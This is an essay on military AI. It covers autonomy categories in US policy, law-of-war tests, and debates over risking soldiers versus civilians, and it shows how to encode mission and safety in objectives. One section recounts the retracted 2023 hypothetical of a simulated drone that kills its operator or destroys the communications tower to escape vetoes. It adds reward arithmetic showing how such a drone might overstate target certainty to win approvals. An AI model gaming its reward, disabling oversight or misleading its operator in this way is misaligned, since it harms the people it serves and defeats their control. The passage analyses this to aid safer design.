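# Mission, Safety and Command Authority in Military AI

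## Background: missions, orders and weapons that select targets

Armed forces use AI in weapons that find and attack targets, and in software that helps staffs pick targets and plan operations. Whoever sets up such a system must give it a mission, limits on whom it may harm, and rules on whose orders it must follow. Much of the engineering, law and policy on military AI concerns what should happen when those instructions conflict.

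Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to destroy an enemy gun that is shelling a river crossing. Two minutes before the drone arrives, a friendly patrol may still be near the gun. It was due to leave an hour ago, but nobody has confirmed that it did. Because of jamming, only fragments of messages get through to or from headquarters. The order to destroy the gun still stands. A strike could kill the patrol, or a farmer sheltering nearby whom no sensor has detected. The commander may now want to stop the attack, or may have learnt that the patrol is safe and want the attack to go ahead, but has no reliable way to tell the drone. Turning back would leave the gun firing at the people on the crossing, so it is not clearly the cautious choice.

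Militaries want autonomous weapons in large part because communication links can fail. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, describes lethal autonomous weapons as a way to operate where communications are degraded or denied and where traditional systems might not work.

### How an order reaches a weapon

Orders travel down the chain of command, the line of authority that runs from a country's political leaders through successive commanders to the person who operates the weapon. Along with the task, a commander normally gives the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end, which guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. If the intent behind the drone's mission is to get a convoy over the river by dawn, striking the gun after the convoy has crossed would follow the order but not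 serve its purpose. A human pilot who knew the intent might recognize this. For a drone to do the same, its designer has to put the purpose into a form that software can use.

Engagement authority is the power to order or permit an attack on a target. Commanders hold it and can delegate all or part of it. For example, a brigade commander might let a drone team attack vehicles in open country but keep every decision about targets in a town. Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from competent authority that set out when, where, against whom and how force may be used. They are often more restrictive than the law, and turning them into checks that a machine can run is hard.

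The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies whatever the ROE say. An attack has to pass three tests:

- Distinction: attackers may aim at combatants and military objectives. They may not aim at civilian objects, or at civilians, unless and for as long as those civilians take a direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality: attackers may not go ahead if they expect harm to civilians and civilian property that would be excessive beside the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
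- Precautions: attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target and to keep civilian harm down, and must call off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful or the civilian harm excessive.

The farmer near the gun matters under all three legal tests. The members of the patrol are soldiers, and proportionality counts harm to civilians, not soldiers, so their protection comes mainly from ROE, orders and safety procedures. Software that checked only those tests could therefore approve a strike on a lawful target that also killed the patrol.

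Each test calls for a judgement about a particular place at a particular moment, and with an autonomous weapon people have to make much of that judgement before launch. US policy allows this. The governing directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person has to assess the environment and decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, after which it can operate without manual control.

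*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), by a former official whose Pentagon office drafted the 2023 text, describes a hypothetical air battle with no working communications. A commander has already authorised the use of force. An operator launches a missile, which then turns on its seeker, searches for a target with a computer-vision algorithm and steers into it. Nobody can override the missile after launch. Horowitz holds that an accountable human has still made the decision, as with the radar-guided missiles that air forces already fire, and that the only difference is a more capable seeker.

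This seems right as an account of responsibility, but it settles less about safety. The commander can judge only what people knew or could foresee at launch, and a patrol can walk into the area afterwards. How much that matters depends on the setting. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to see autonomous weapons working well without a loss of human accountability. He finds it easier to imagine someone demonstrating accurate attacks on ships or aircraft than on individual people, where the weapon would have to judge whether each person is a combatant. He thinks an autonomous tank is probably among the hardest things to build and test.

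Nobody has specified how much judgement is "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts that the US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness in a 2016 statement, arguing that the right level depends on the weapon's operating environment. That is a fair point about weapons in general, but it leaves the designer of a particular weapon without a number or a test to meet.

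### Three levels of autonomy

The Department of Defense sorts weapons by what is left for the operator to decide after activation.

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Selecting a target means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Such weapons predate the current interest in AI. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters, and according to Just Security, it arguably met the US definition. Its operators chose the kind of target, and the drone found the particular radar. A more recent candidate is the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that searches an area and then dives onto its target) that Russia deployed in February 2025. It can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without a radio link, though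 the description of it as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, and Ukraine is a party to the war.

Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons. They can select and engage targets without operator input, but they are designed to let an operator end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon fails. The standard example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun in service since 1980 that defends ships against missiles and aircraft at close range. According to Horowitz, a human normally controls the gun directly, but if more threats come in than a person can track and engage, the operator switches on an automatic mode that engages them faster than a human could. He counts both the commander's authorisation to defend the ship with Phalanx and the operator's decision to switch modes as human judgements.

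A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Most of today's precision-guided weapons are semi-autonomous. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing the data link, but operators did most of the flying and gave up control only for the final dive.

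A weapon can be heavily automated and still count as "semi-autonomous" under the Department of Defense definition. It may search for, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the targets the operator has selected, time the shot and home in, provided that the operator decides which targets to engage. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch. For these missiles, the definition relies on crews' tactics and procedures to make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. A friendly aircraft that strays into that view could still be hit.

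The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on the phrase "specific target group". The directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, a particular formation of tanks and a particular flotilla of vessels. A general class of target, or a type such as one model of tank, does not qualify. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The definition does not settle whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The commander's intent might well cover the scattered tanks, but the operator's selection, strictly read, covered a formation that no longer exists. If the swarm then attacks something unlawfully, it is also unclear whether the commander who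 approved the original target is responsible.

A second difficulty is that the levels describe how people intend to use a weapon as much as what it can do. The manufacturer Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to run a whole mission while an operator watches and can step in, which would make them operator-supervised. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still make the final call on each target, which makes them semi-autonomous in use. So a change of settings or orders alone can move the same aircraft up a level, and someone looking at it from outside could not tell.

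Disputes about past use of autonomous weapons are hard to settle. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council said that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone was used in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

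US policy bans none of the three levels. The Congressional Research Service and Horowitz both stress this because officials and news reports often get it wrong. Horowitz adds that the drafters deliberately left the phrase "human in the loop" out of the directive. It is less certain whether the United States has fielded an offensive autonomous weapon. Just Security found no report of one, but also no direct Pentagon statement that none exist. The definitions may change, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

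### Software that proposes targets and plans

A weapon applies force, while decision-support software gives people a list of possible targets, an estimate of where friendly units are, or a plan of attack to act on. US Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems and expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not seem to cover a program that ranks targets for a commander, however much of the analysis the program performs.

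NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, quotes an official saying that the Pentagon's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. On the same day, the department announced a network of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of several steps) to give commanders faster access to information. But Bloomberg had also seen a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April without public disclosure. Its new chapter on the future states that humans initiate actions at present, and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. The two accounts can both be true, since the official was describing the present and the chapter a possible future, but the official's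 reassurance may not hold for long.

Some analysts think the present definitions already draw the line in the wrong place. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when and what to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, whichever drone or missile carries out the strike. Just Security says only that it is unclear where planning agents fall under these definitions.

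The CSIS argument is persuasive in the river case. Suppose targeting software had placed the gun 300 metres from its true position, or had marked the patrol as gone. A semi-autonomous drone with a conscientious operator would act on that error just as an autonomous one would, unless the operator had an independent way to check. However, a staff officer's map can also be wrong, and maps are not considered weapons. The case for treating the software differently from a map is strongest where people approve its proposals faster than they could check them.

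### Friendly fire and unintended engagement

Friendly fire, also called fratricide, is fire that hits one's own or allied forces by mistake. By the usual count, it caused 35 of the 148 US combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, or about 24 percent. That share was high partly because Iraqi forces killed so few Americans. A war with as many friendly fire deaths but more deaths from enemy fire would have a much smaller percentage. The figure also does not measure the performance of autonomous weapons, since human crews had picked the target in most of these cases. It does give a sense of how often trained people with modern sensors shot at their own side, which is the baseline any automated system has to improve on.

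Unintended engagement is the broader term in US policy. The Department of Defense defines it as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the ROE and the commander's intent allow. If the drone's strike killed the farmer, it would be an unintended engagement only if his death exceeded those limits, and it would not be friendly fire in either case. Killing the patrol would ordinarily be both an unintended engagement and friendly fire. The definition is harder to apply when an operator deliberately targets a vehicle he is sure is hostile and it turns out to be friendly, because he intended to hit that vehicle but did not intend to hit his own side.

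The directive is meant to make failures that could lead to unintended engagements less likely and less harmful. It defines failure as almost any loss of intended function, whether from coding errors, human mistakes, jamming, decoys or degraded communications. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The drone at the river cannot reach an operator while its link is down, so the rule would point towards breaking off if the patrol's possible presence puts the strike outside those limits.

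However, the same document defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It states that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The definition sets no figure for "acceptable".

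## Which comes first: the mission, one's own forces or civilians

The number of unintended engagements a military should accept depends partly on what it would lose by preventing them. At the river crossing, holding fire would spare the patrol and the farmer but leave the people on the crossing exposed to the enemy gun. Military doctrine has terms for part of this choice but no fixed ranking of the mission, one's own forces and civilians, though the law settles a little more.

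### Risk to mission and risk to force

US commanders divide the dangers of an operation into risk to mission, the danger that it will not achieve its objective, and risk to force, the danger to the people and equipment that carry it out. Lowering one often raises the other. A commander who sends infantry across a river at night to storm an enemy gun has a better chance of silencing it before a convoy arrives, but will probably lose soldiers. Waiting for daylight and artillery support would be safer for the infantry but more dangerous for the convoy.

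Doctrine has no general rule for choosing between the mission and safety, but it does specify who may choose. Staffs grade each danger by likelihood and severity, look for ways to reduce it, and refer the remaining risk to a commander with the authority to accept it. In the US Army, a company commander can typically accept only a low risk, and one who thinks the mission justifies a greater risk must ask a higher commander to accept it. Battalion and brigade commanders can accept more, and only a general can accept the highest grade.

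*Risk Hindered Decision Making*, published in The Strategy Bridge, reduces the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 49-page risk manual to one maxim, "Accept no unnecessary risk". It dismisses "risk to mission" and "risk to force" as legacy terms or fallacies with no use in strategic competition. That seems too harsh, since a commander choosing how to cross a river could use both terms. But a risk is unnecessary only if the commander can avoid it without harming the mission, so the maxim doesn't address the difficult decisions, which are about risks he can't avoid that way.

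A fixed ranking would give absurd results. A battalion could die delivering routine supplies if the mission always came first, and nobody would leave the base if protecting the force did. So doctrine leaves the decision to a commander who knows how important the objective is that day. Autonomy makes this harder because the commander who could accept a high risk may be out of contact when a drone encounters it. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand which risks the drone may take without approval.

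Civilian protection enters through the law and the rules of engagement (ROE), and sometimes through the mission itself. Kasher and Yadlin, an Israeli philosopher and a former Israeli general, write in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism* (2016) that US forces in Afghanistan had the task of protecting the population, whereas Israel limits civilian harm in Gaza only because ethics, morality and law oblige it to. Planning software that counted civilian deaths purely as damage to the mission might protect people quite well in a campaign for popular support, but it would protect them badly where the campaign could succeed without that support.

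According to *The Most Moral Army in the World*, a critique of Israeli military ethics, the "Human Life" section of the Israeli army's code covers soldiers and their comrades but never mentions noncombatants. The critique also cites a reader who concluded that the code ranks human life, supposedly its highest value, below the success of the mission.

The US directive on autonomous weapons defines "failure" in a way that rules out safety achieved "by never engaging targets". Anyone who fields a weapon, even a rifle, accepts some chance of hitting the wrong people, and the definition reflects this. But it also makes meeting mission objectives part of adequate safety, so a drone that avoided nearly all mistakes by hardly ever attacking would not meet the standard.

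The definition does not cover a weapon that cannot do its job at an acceptable level of risk. Other provisions help somewhat. People who use the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and before development begins, senior officials must verify that the design and the plan for using it account for "risks to non-targets". The patrol and the farmer are both non-targets, and the directive does not rank one above the other. The Department of Defense's research and engineering chief is also responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so figures may exist for particular weapons, but the directive contains none.

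### What the law fixes and leaves open

Attackers may not aim at civilians, however important the mission is. Under the proportionality rule, a more important military target can justify more incidental harm to civilians. But once that harm is judged excessive, the attacker cannot appeal to the mission again to justify the attack.

It is tempting to turn all of this into hard limits, conditions that an action must meet before the software weighs its value to the mission. That works for the ban on aiming at civilians. It does not quite work for proportionality, since the program would need an estimate of the military advantage before it could apply the test. (The next section takes up the mathematics of limits and rankings.)

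The law does not specify how much danger soldiers must accept to spare civilians. According to Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guidance on the law of war, the duty of precaution requires changes of plan only "as necessary and feasible". It is unclear whether a tactic that will probably get several soldiers killed counts as feasible.

Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, finds that the law addresses the choice between protecting soldiers and protecting civilians only indirectly, through the weight an attacker may give to force protection as a military advantage. The greater that weight, the more civilian deaths count as proportionate. Luban argues that the weight cannot be absolute, because an army with superior weapons could then destroy all opposition from a distance and the proportionality rule would have no point. Soldiers therefore cannot shift all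 of the risk onto civilians, but the law does not quantify how much they may shift. He is firmer that the law of war does not distinguish between a state's own civilians and the enemy's.

He considers a case in which troops invade a city where enemy fighters have scattered among the residents. The troops can go from house to house, under orders to hold fire when civilians are present except in unmistakable self-defence. Or they can use artillery, aircraft and drones from far away, which protects them but destroys whole buildings. NATO pilots had a similar choice over Kosovo in 1999. They bombed from high altitude to avoid anti-aircraft fire and suffered no combat deaths, but reportedly were less accurate and killed more civilians than they would have from a lower altitude.

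Luban points out that this choice is hard even to describe neutrally. Someone who expects soldiers to take risks for civilians sees fighting from a distance as cowardice, while someone who expects them to protect themselves sees going in close as heroism. He also notes that the army can withdraw, stay put or go around the building. A planning program that offered a commander only two ways to attack would hide those options.

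### Whose lives come first: Kasher and Yadlin against Margalit and Walzer

In 2005 the philosopher Asa Kasher, who had written the Israeli army's first code of ethics, and Amos Yadlin, who then commanded the army's College of National Defense, proposed an order of priority for sparing lives. As Luban summarises it, a state's own civilians and others under its "effective control" come first, then its soldiers, then civilians outside its control. Kasher and Yadlin argue that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, to whom the state owes protection, and that it owes no such protection to foreigners in territory it does not control.

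The philosopher Jeff McMahan calls this kind of view "the priority of combatants". He contrasts it with the traditional just-war view, on which combatants must accept greater danger to themselves for the sake of civilians, though its supporters disagree about how much. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011) describes a version of the traditional view in which soldiers must take on extra risk until the mission would fail. It objects that this version treats soldiers' lives as a matter of military necessity, and so sets up a false choice between soldiers and civilians.

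Margalit and Walzer (2009), in *Israel: Civilians & Combatants*, reject the Israeli ranking. Their rule, which Rocker (2009), in *Bombing civilians*, picks out, is to fight around the other side's noncombatants "with the same care as if your citizens were noncombatants". To defend it, they imagine that Hezbollah has captured a kibbutz and the Israeli army must retake it. The army would surely take risks to spare Israelis held there. They then change who the captives are:

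- American Jews who came to support Israel. It seems wrong to take less care because of their passports.
- American Jews who came to protest against Israeli policy. An army should not take less care because of people's opinions.
- Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah brought in as human shields after the Israelis had escaped. They are foreigners too, and they are in the same danger.

If the army should take equal care each time, nationality cannot justify the ranking.

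Kasher and Yadlin replied in the New York Review of Books in June 2009 that the kibbutz example was a straw man. They argued that the kibbutz is in Israel and therefore under Israel's effective control, so everyone in it should get the higher level of care. Margalit and Walzer answered that an army with effective control of a place would not need to attack it. Luban thinks Margalit and Walzer won this exchange.

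Kasher and Yadlin later defined effective control more carefully, as having established authority and being able to use it, if necessary by fighting. Under this definition, the kibbutz again counts as being under Israeli control. But a strong army may also be able to impose its will by fighting in a foreign city, so the difference between the two cases now depends almost entirely on "established authority". That seems a weak reason for soldiers to take a risk for one family and refuse it for another in the same danger.

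A better objection concerns a state's special duties to its own people. The political scientist Shlomo Avineri wrote that no democratic government would endanger its soldiers to defend enemy civilians as it would to defend its own. Margalit and Walzer accepted that a state may send commandos to rescue its citizens, as Israel did at Entebbe in 1976, without owing foreigners a rescue. But they denied that citizenship matters when the army itself is creating the danger. This distinction seems right, because special duties give a state reasons to help some people more than others but are a much weaker justification for endangering outsiders more freely.

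The two sides also disagree about what care involves. Kasher and Yadlin accept that soldiers must take on burdens to reduce civilian harm, but deny that these burdens have to put them in danger. They point to the leaflets and more than 150,000 warning calls that Israel issued during its 2008–09 operation in Gaza. Margalit and Walzer reply that some people always stay behind, because they are ill, are caring for someone who is ill, or have nowhere to go. An army therefore has to find out whether civilians have left, and that will probably put soldiers at risk.

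Kasher and Yadlin make a stronger argument against the vagueness of Walzer's position that soldiers should accept "some risk" to spare civilians. They argue that if each brigade commander sets his own level of risk, units cannot coordinate, and a soldier who asks why the state is endangering him gets an answer that depends on his commander's taste. They deny that they want zero risk for soldiers, who already face enemy fire, mines and tunnels, but they distinguish justified risk from excessive risk. They consider it excessive to send soldiers to separate fighters from their neighbours after thorough warnings have been given and most of the neighbours have left.

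Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, answers that Kasher and Yadlin cannot hold this view and also uphold proportionality. Sometimes the safest attack for the soldiers would do disproportionate harm, and the lawful alternative would be more dangerous for them. Anyone who accepts proportionality therefore accepts some added risk to soldiers. In reply to the soldier's question, Walzer thinks a government can properly give avoiding the deaths of innocent people as one of its reasons.

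Kasher and Yadlin count soldiers' safety as part of the military advantage, so on their view the attack that is safest for soldiers would be disproportionate less often. But unless soldiers' safety outweighs any harm to civilians, that attack will still sometimes be disproportionate, and Walzer's reply holds in those cases. A letter writer in the New York Review of Books objected that Israel's soldiers are mostly conscripts, for whom death is not an occupational risk as it is for professionals. That might reduce the risk a state can ask them to take, but not obviously to zero.

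Walzer concedes that "some risk" gives no precise guidance, and leaves officers to weigh it in the field. Software cannot apply the phrase until somebody turns it into settings, which every copy will then share. That would give Kasher and Yadlin the uniformity they ask for, but it would also repeat any mistake in the settings across the fleet.

### When nobody is on board

The argument for ranking soldiers above foreign civilians applies only when a soldier is at risk. When a vehicle has no crew, the state no longer has to justify endangering a citizen in uniform. An uncrewed aircraft can fly low to see a target better, or circle for another ten minutes, without putting a pilot in danger. Precautions that would be too dangerous with a pilot aboard may therefore become feasible, and skipping them is harder to excuse.

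Luban thinks whoever writes the ROE is better placed than the soldier to set the level of risk, partly because everyone has a personal reason to prefer his own life. With an uncrewed vehicle, or a drone flown from another continent, nobody at the scene need have such a reason. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) write in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* that remote pilots still suffer fatigue, distress and overload, which slow their reactions and cause errors, while AI is immune to such strain. But an AI system can still mistake a patrol for the enemy.

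The machine matters too, because people depend on what it does. If the enemy shoots down the drone while it looks for the patrol, the gun will go on shelling the crossing, and the commander may have to send infantry instead. When a machine is protecting people nearby, a threat to it is also a threat to them, and much of the old case for firing early applies again.

### An uncrewed aircraft escorting a crewed one

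Suppose a pilot is flying a fighter with an uncrewed escort a few kilometres ahead. The escort carries sensors, a radar jammer and missiles. An enemy missile is heading for the fighter, and the escort could draw it away but would be destroyed.

Commanders should normally be willing to lose the escort to save the pilot. Both sides of the dispute over civilians would agree, since they disagreed about how to weigh some people's lives against others', and the escort is a machine. An exception may be justified if the jammer is also protecting three transport aircraft, whose crews would be exposed without it, or if wreckage might fall on a town. The warning could also be false, and software that gave up the escort on every doubtful warning would leave the pilot with no protection when a real missile came.

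If the missile is heading for the escort, shooting it down is an easy decision, because this harms nobody unless debris lands on them. Shooting at the aircraft that launched the missile could kill the pilot. In wartime the escort does not need to claim self-defence to do so, because an identified enemy fighter is a lawful target whether or not it has fired. Self-defence matters more when the rules of engagement otherwise restrict fire, as on a peacetime patrol, or when nobody is sure whose aircraft it is.

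In that situation a human crew may be allowed to fire on incomplete evidence of hostile intent, which a later section covers, because waiting for certainty could kill them. An uncrewed escort flying alone puts no crew at risk by waiting, so it should need better evidence than a crewed aircraft would before it fires. It can turn away or take another look. If the other aircraft turns out to be an airliner or an ally, nobody will have died, and if it turns out to be hostile, the military may lose the escort.

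The answer changes if the unidentified aircraft could attack the pilot next. Losing the escort would then expose him, so the case for firing early grows with the danger he is in. That reason disappears once he has flown home. A single threshold for firing, set before take-off, cannot account for these changes. The software needs a current estimate of who depends on the escort, and it may not have one if the link to the pilot has failed.

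The US Department of Defense normally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, but it exempts operator-supervised weapons that select materiel targets (equipment rather than people) to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels. A similar exemption covers the defence of crewed platforms and staffed installations, but only against attacks that leave little time to react or arrive in overwhelming numbers. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles and vessels has no such condition.

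Oddly, the wording could exempt a weapon that defends an empty boat from senior review in circumstances where it would not exempt one that defends a crewed ship. This may be an accident of drafting. The exemption concerns review and does not authorise anyone to fire, so the law and the rules of engagement still apply. The limit to materiel targets protects people less than it might seem to, because aircraft and vehicles are materiel in ordinary military usage and may have people inside.

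### Why a weapon cannot follow Asimov's laws

The best-known ranking of priorities for machines comes from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround", in which robots follow three ordered laws. First, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. Third, it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two.

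Putting the machine's survival last suits an uncrewed escort, but the rest of the ordering does not. A weapon is meant to injure people or threaten to, so one that obeyed the ban on injury could never attack anyone. The US definition of failure rules out this outcome, "never engaging targets". The ban also doesn't settle what to do when an enemy pilot is about to kill a friendly one, because shooting him down injures a human being and holding fire allows one to come to harm.

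A designer could rewrite the ban to protect everyone except lawful targets. The machine would then have to work out who is a lawful target and how much harm to bystanders is excessive, the questions the simple ranking was supposed to avoid. The law on obedience also needs changing because it covers orders from any human being, and a weapon has to refuse orders from the enemy and from friendly people without engagement authority.

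Even in Asimov's story, the ranking of the laws does not hold firmly. A robot with an unusually strong drive to protect itself receives a casually worded order to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. Its drives to obey and to protect itself balance, so it circles the pool without completing the task or giving up. Asimov's robots weigh the laws against each other by strength rather than following a strict order of priority.

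The candidate rankings compare as follows. The last row is the one that the escort example supports.

| Ranking, highest first | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|
| Mission, civilians, own soldiers (the traditional view that the Foreign Policy Research Institute describes) | Soldiers, until the mission would fail; civilians, where sparing them would make it fail |
| Civilians under the state's control, own soldiers, other civilians (Kasher and Yadlin) | Mainly civilians outside the state's control |
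| All civilians alike, with soldiers accepting some risk to spare them (Margalit and Walzer) | Soldiers, by an amount that officers judge; civilians, where the remaining harm is proportionate |
| All human beings, orders, the machine (Asimov) | Anyone whom the weapon could have defended only by force |
| Legal limits, then people and mission as the commander weighs them, then the uncrewed platform | The platform first, and later anyone who needed its protection |

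## Combining mission goals and safety limits in one objective

For software to rank the mission against people's safety, someone must write that ranking as a score to maximise or a rule to obey. The best-known example of getting this wrong is a thought experiment, not a real test, in which a drone attacks its own operator.

### The drone that attacks its operator

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, said at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023 that the Air Force had been training a drone in simulation to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was* reproduces his remarks. In his account, the drone earned points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator gave the final go-ahead and sometimes refused it, so the drone killed the operator. When the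 trainers began deducting points for that, he said, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

On 2 June the society published a correction in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run any such simulation. *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed* (Tuquero, 2023), a PolitiFact fact-check, rated the claim of a simulation false. Hamilton still maintained that anyone could see the outcome was plausible without running the experiment. The story is not evidence of how real drones behave, but its logic can be tested with simple arithmetic.

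Suppose there are 10 sites worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes three. A drone that obeys earns 70 points, and one that ignores the vetoes earns 100. If it can ignore them only by silencing the operator, killing the operator gains the drone 30 points. A 50-point penalty for harming the operator lowers that plan's score to 50, which is worse than obeying. But destroying the radio link still earns the full 100 because it carries no penalty. The penalty protects the operator only when there are few vetoes. With six vetoes, obeying earns 40 points and killing the operator earns 50.

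A designer could penalise attacks on the tower, then on the relay aircraft and the ground antenna, but would have to think of every such target in advance. Awarding points only for strikes that the operator has authorised works better. Silencing the operator then earns the drone nothing, because no more authorisations arrive. However, the drone would still earn 30 more points if the operator approved the three remaining sites, so training could favour whatever makes approval more likely, such as overstating the certainty that a site is active. To remove that gain, the designer would need to have the drone's reports checked independently, or base the score on whether the approval was correct.

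The War Zone asked how the drone could have gone ahead at all if it needed human approval for each strike. The story makes sense only if the drone could fire unless its operator said no, because a drone that had to wait for a yes would gain nothing from losing contact with its operator. The War Zone also asked why the drone merely lost points for attacking friendly forces, when the designers could have used geofencing (software boundaries that it cannot cross) to make such attacks impossible. A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, whereas geofencing would block the attack regardless of the reward.

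### Weights, limits and rankings

Suppose the drone at the river crossing can strike now, check for the patrol first and risk losing the target, or abort. The figures below are invented. The last three columns score each option when one friendly-fire incident counts as much as 10, 50 or 200 successful missions.

| Option | Chance of success | Chance of killing friendly troops | Score at 10 | Score at 50 | Score at 200 |
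|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.70 | −0.10 | −3.10 |
| Check first | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.55 | 0.35 | −0.40 |
| Abort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These scores are weighted sums. If M(a) is the chance that action *a* succeeds and H(a) is the chance that it kills friendly troops, the software picks the action with the highest value of

M(a) − λ·H(a)

where λ is the number of missions that one friendly loss is worth. Striking now adds 0.3 to the chance of success and 0.015 to the risk, compared with checking first. It therefore wins as long as λ is below 0.3 ÷ 0.015, or 20. Checking first wins between 20 and 120, and above 120 the drone aborts.

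A weighted sum always gives an answer, and it requires somebody to state how much mission success would justify the loss of a life. Many people will find that distasteful, but a commander who approves a risky strike makes the same kind of judgment without writing it down. The more serious problem is that, with any finite weight on harm, a sufficiently important mission can justify any harm, which is incompatible with the legal ban on targeting civilians.

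A hard limit avoids this. The software picks the action with the highest M(a) among those that satisfy

H(a) ≤ 0.01

Striking now fails the test, so the drone checks first. This kind of limit, on the probability of an event, is a chance constraint.

For a series of decisions, engineers often use a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a problem as a set of states, the actions available in each, the chances of moving from one state to another, and a reward at each step. The constrained version adds a cost at each step. The software then looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in every state, that maximises

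E[Σ reward] subject to E[Σ cost] ≤ d

where E is the average over everything that might happen and *d* is the limit.

Limits on averages can behave oddly. If the limit is on the expected number of deaths, a 1 in 100 chance of killing one soldier counts the same as a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing ten, whereas under a chance constraint the second counts as ten times safer. And if the drone only has to keep its average risk at 0.01 over many attacks, the best policy is to strike at once in a third of them, chosen at random, and check first in the rest. This raises the success rate from 0.6 to 0.7, but it exposes randomly chosen patrols to a risk of 0.02, which a commander would struggle to defend to the soldiers' families.

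A hard limit also does not distinguish between risks below it. Under a limit of 0.01, the software would choose a strike with a 0.90 chance of success and a risk of 0.0099 over one with a 0.89 chance of success and a risk of 0.0001. The obvious remedy is to apply the limit first and then use a weighted sum to choose among the permitted actions.

Strict ordering, also called lexicographic ordering, needs neither a weight nor a limit. With safety first, the software finds the actions with the lowest H(a) and uses M(a) only to break ties. In the example it aborts, since no other option has zero risk. It would abort even if checking first had a risk of only one in a million. A weighted sum would abort in that case only if λ exceeded 600,000, and a smaller risk would require a larger λ.

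*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), motivated in part by AI safety, sets out axioms under which rational choice follows a strict order of priorities. It makes clear that even an infinitesimal gain on the first priority outweighs a large gain on the second. Risk estimates from real sensors almost never tie exactly, so if a weapon put safety strictly first, the mission would almost never affect its choices and it would rarely fire.

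Software can learn such an ordering. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) give methods for doing this with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect reward. They prove that the methods converge on policies that are optimal under a strict ordering, and test them as a way to impose safety constraints.

Designers can relax the ordering by adding slack, so that the software considers every action whose risk is within some margin of the lowest and picks the most effective one. The drone checks first if the margin is 0.005 but strikes without checking if it is 0.02.

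Slack makes learning harder, though. The standard method for solving a Markov decision process uses the Bellman equation, which computes a state's value from the immediate reward and the value of the states that follow. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this equation does not apply to these problems, and that the few earlier methods were heuristics without guarantees. Some could not even reach the goal state. Roughly, the right action may depend on how much of the risk allowance the system has already used, which its current position does not show. Tercan and Prabhu propose fixes and a new algorithm, which they have tried on benchmark problems.

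Slack and a hard limit have looked similar so far because aborting has no risk. They differ when every option is dangerous. Suppose H also counts harm to friendly troops at the crossing, and a gun left firing has a 4 percent chance of killing some of them. Aborting then has a risk of 0.04. Checking first has a risk of about 0.021, since it fails to destroy the gun 40 percent of the time, and striking now has a risk of about 0.024. Strict safety-first ordering therefore selects checking first. If the gun instead has a 10 percent chance of killing some of the troops, striking now is the safest option and the same ordering selects it.

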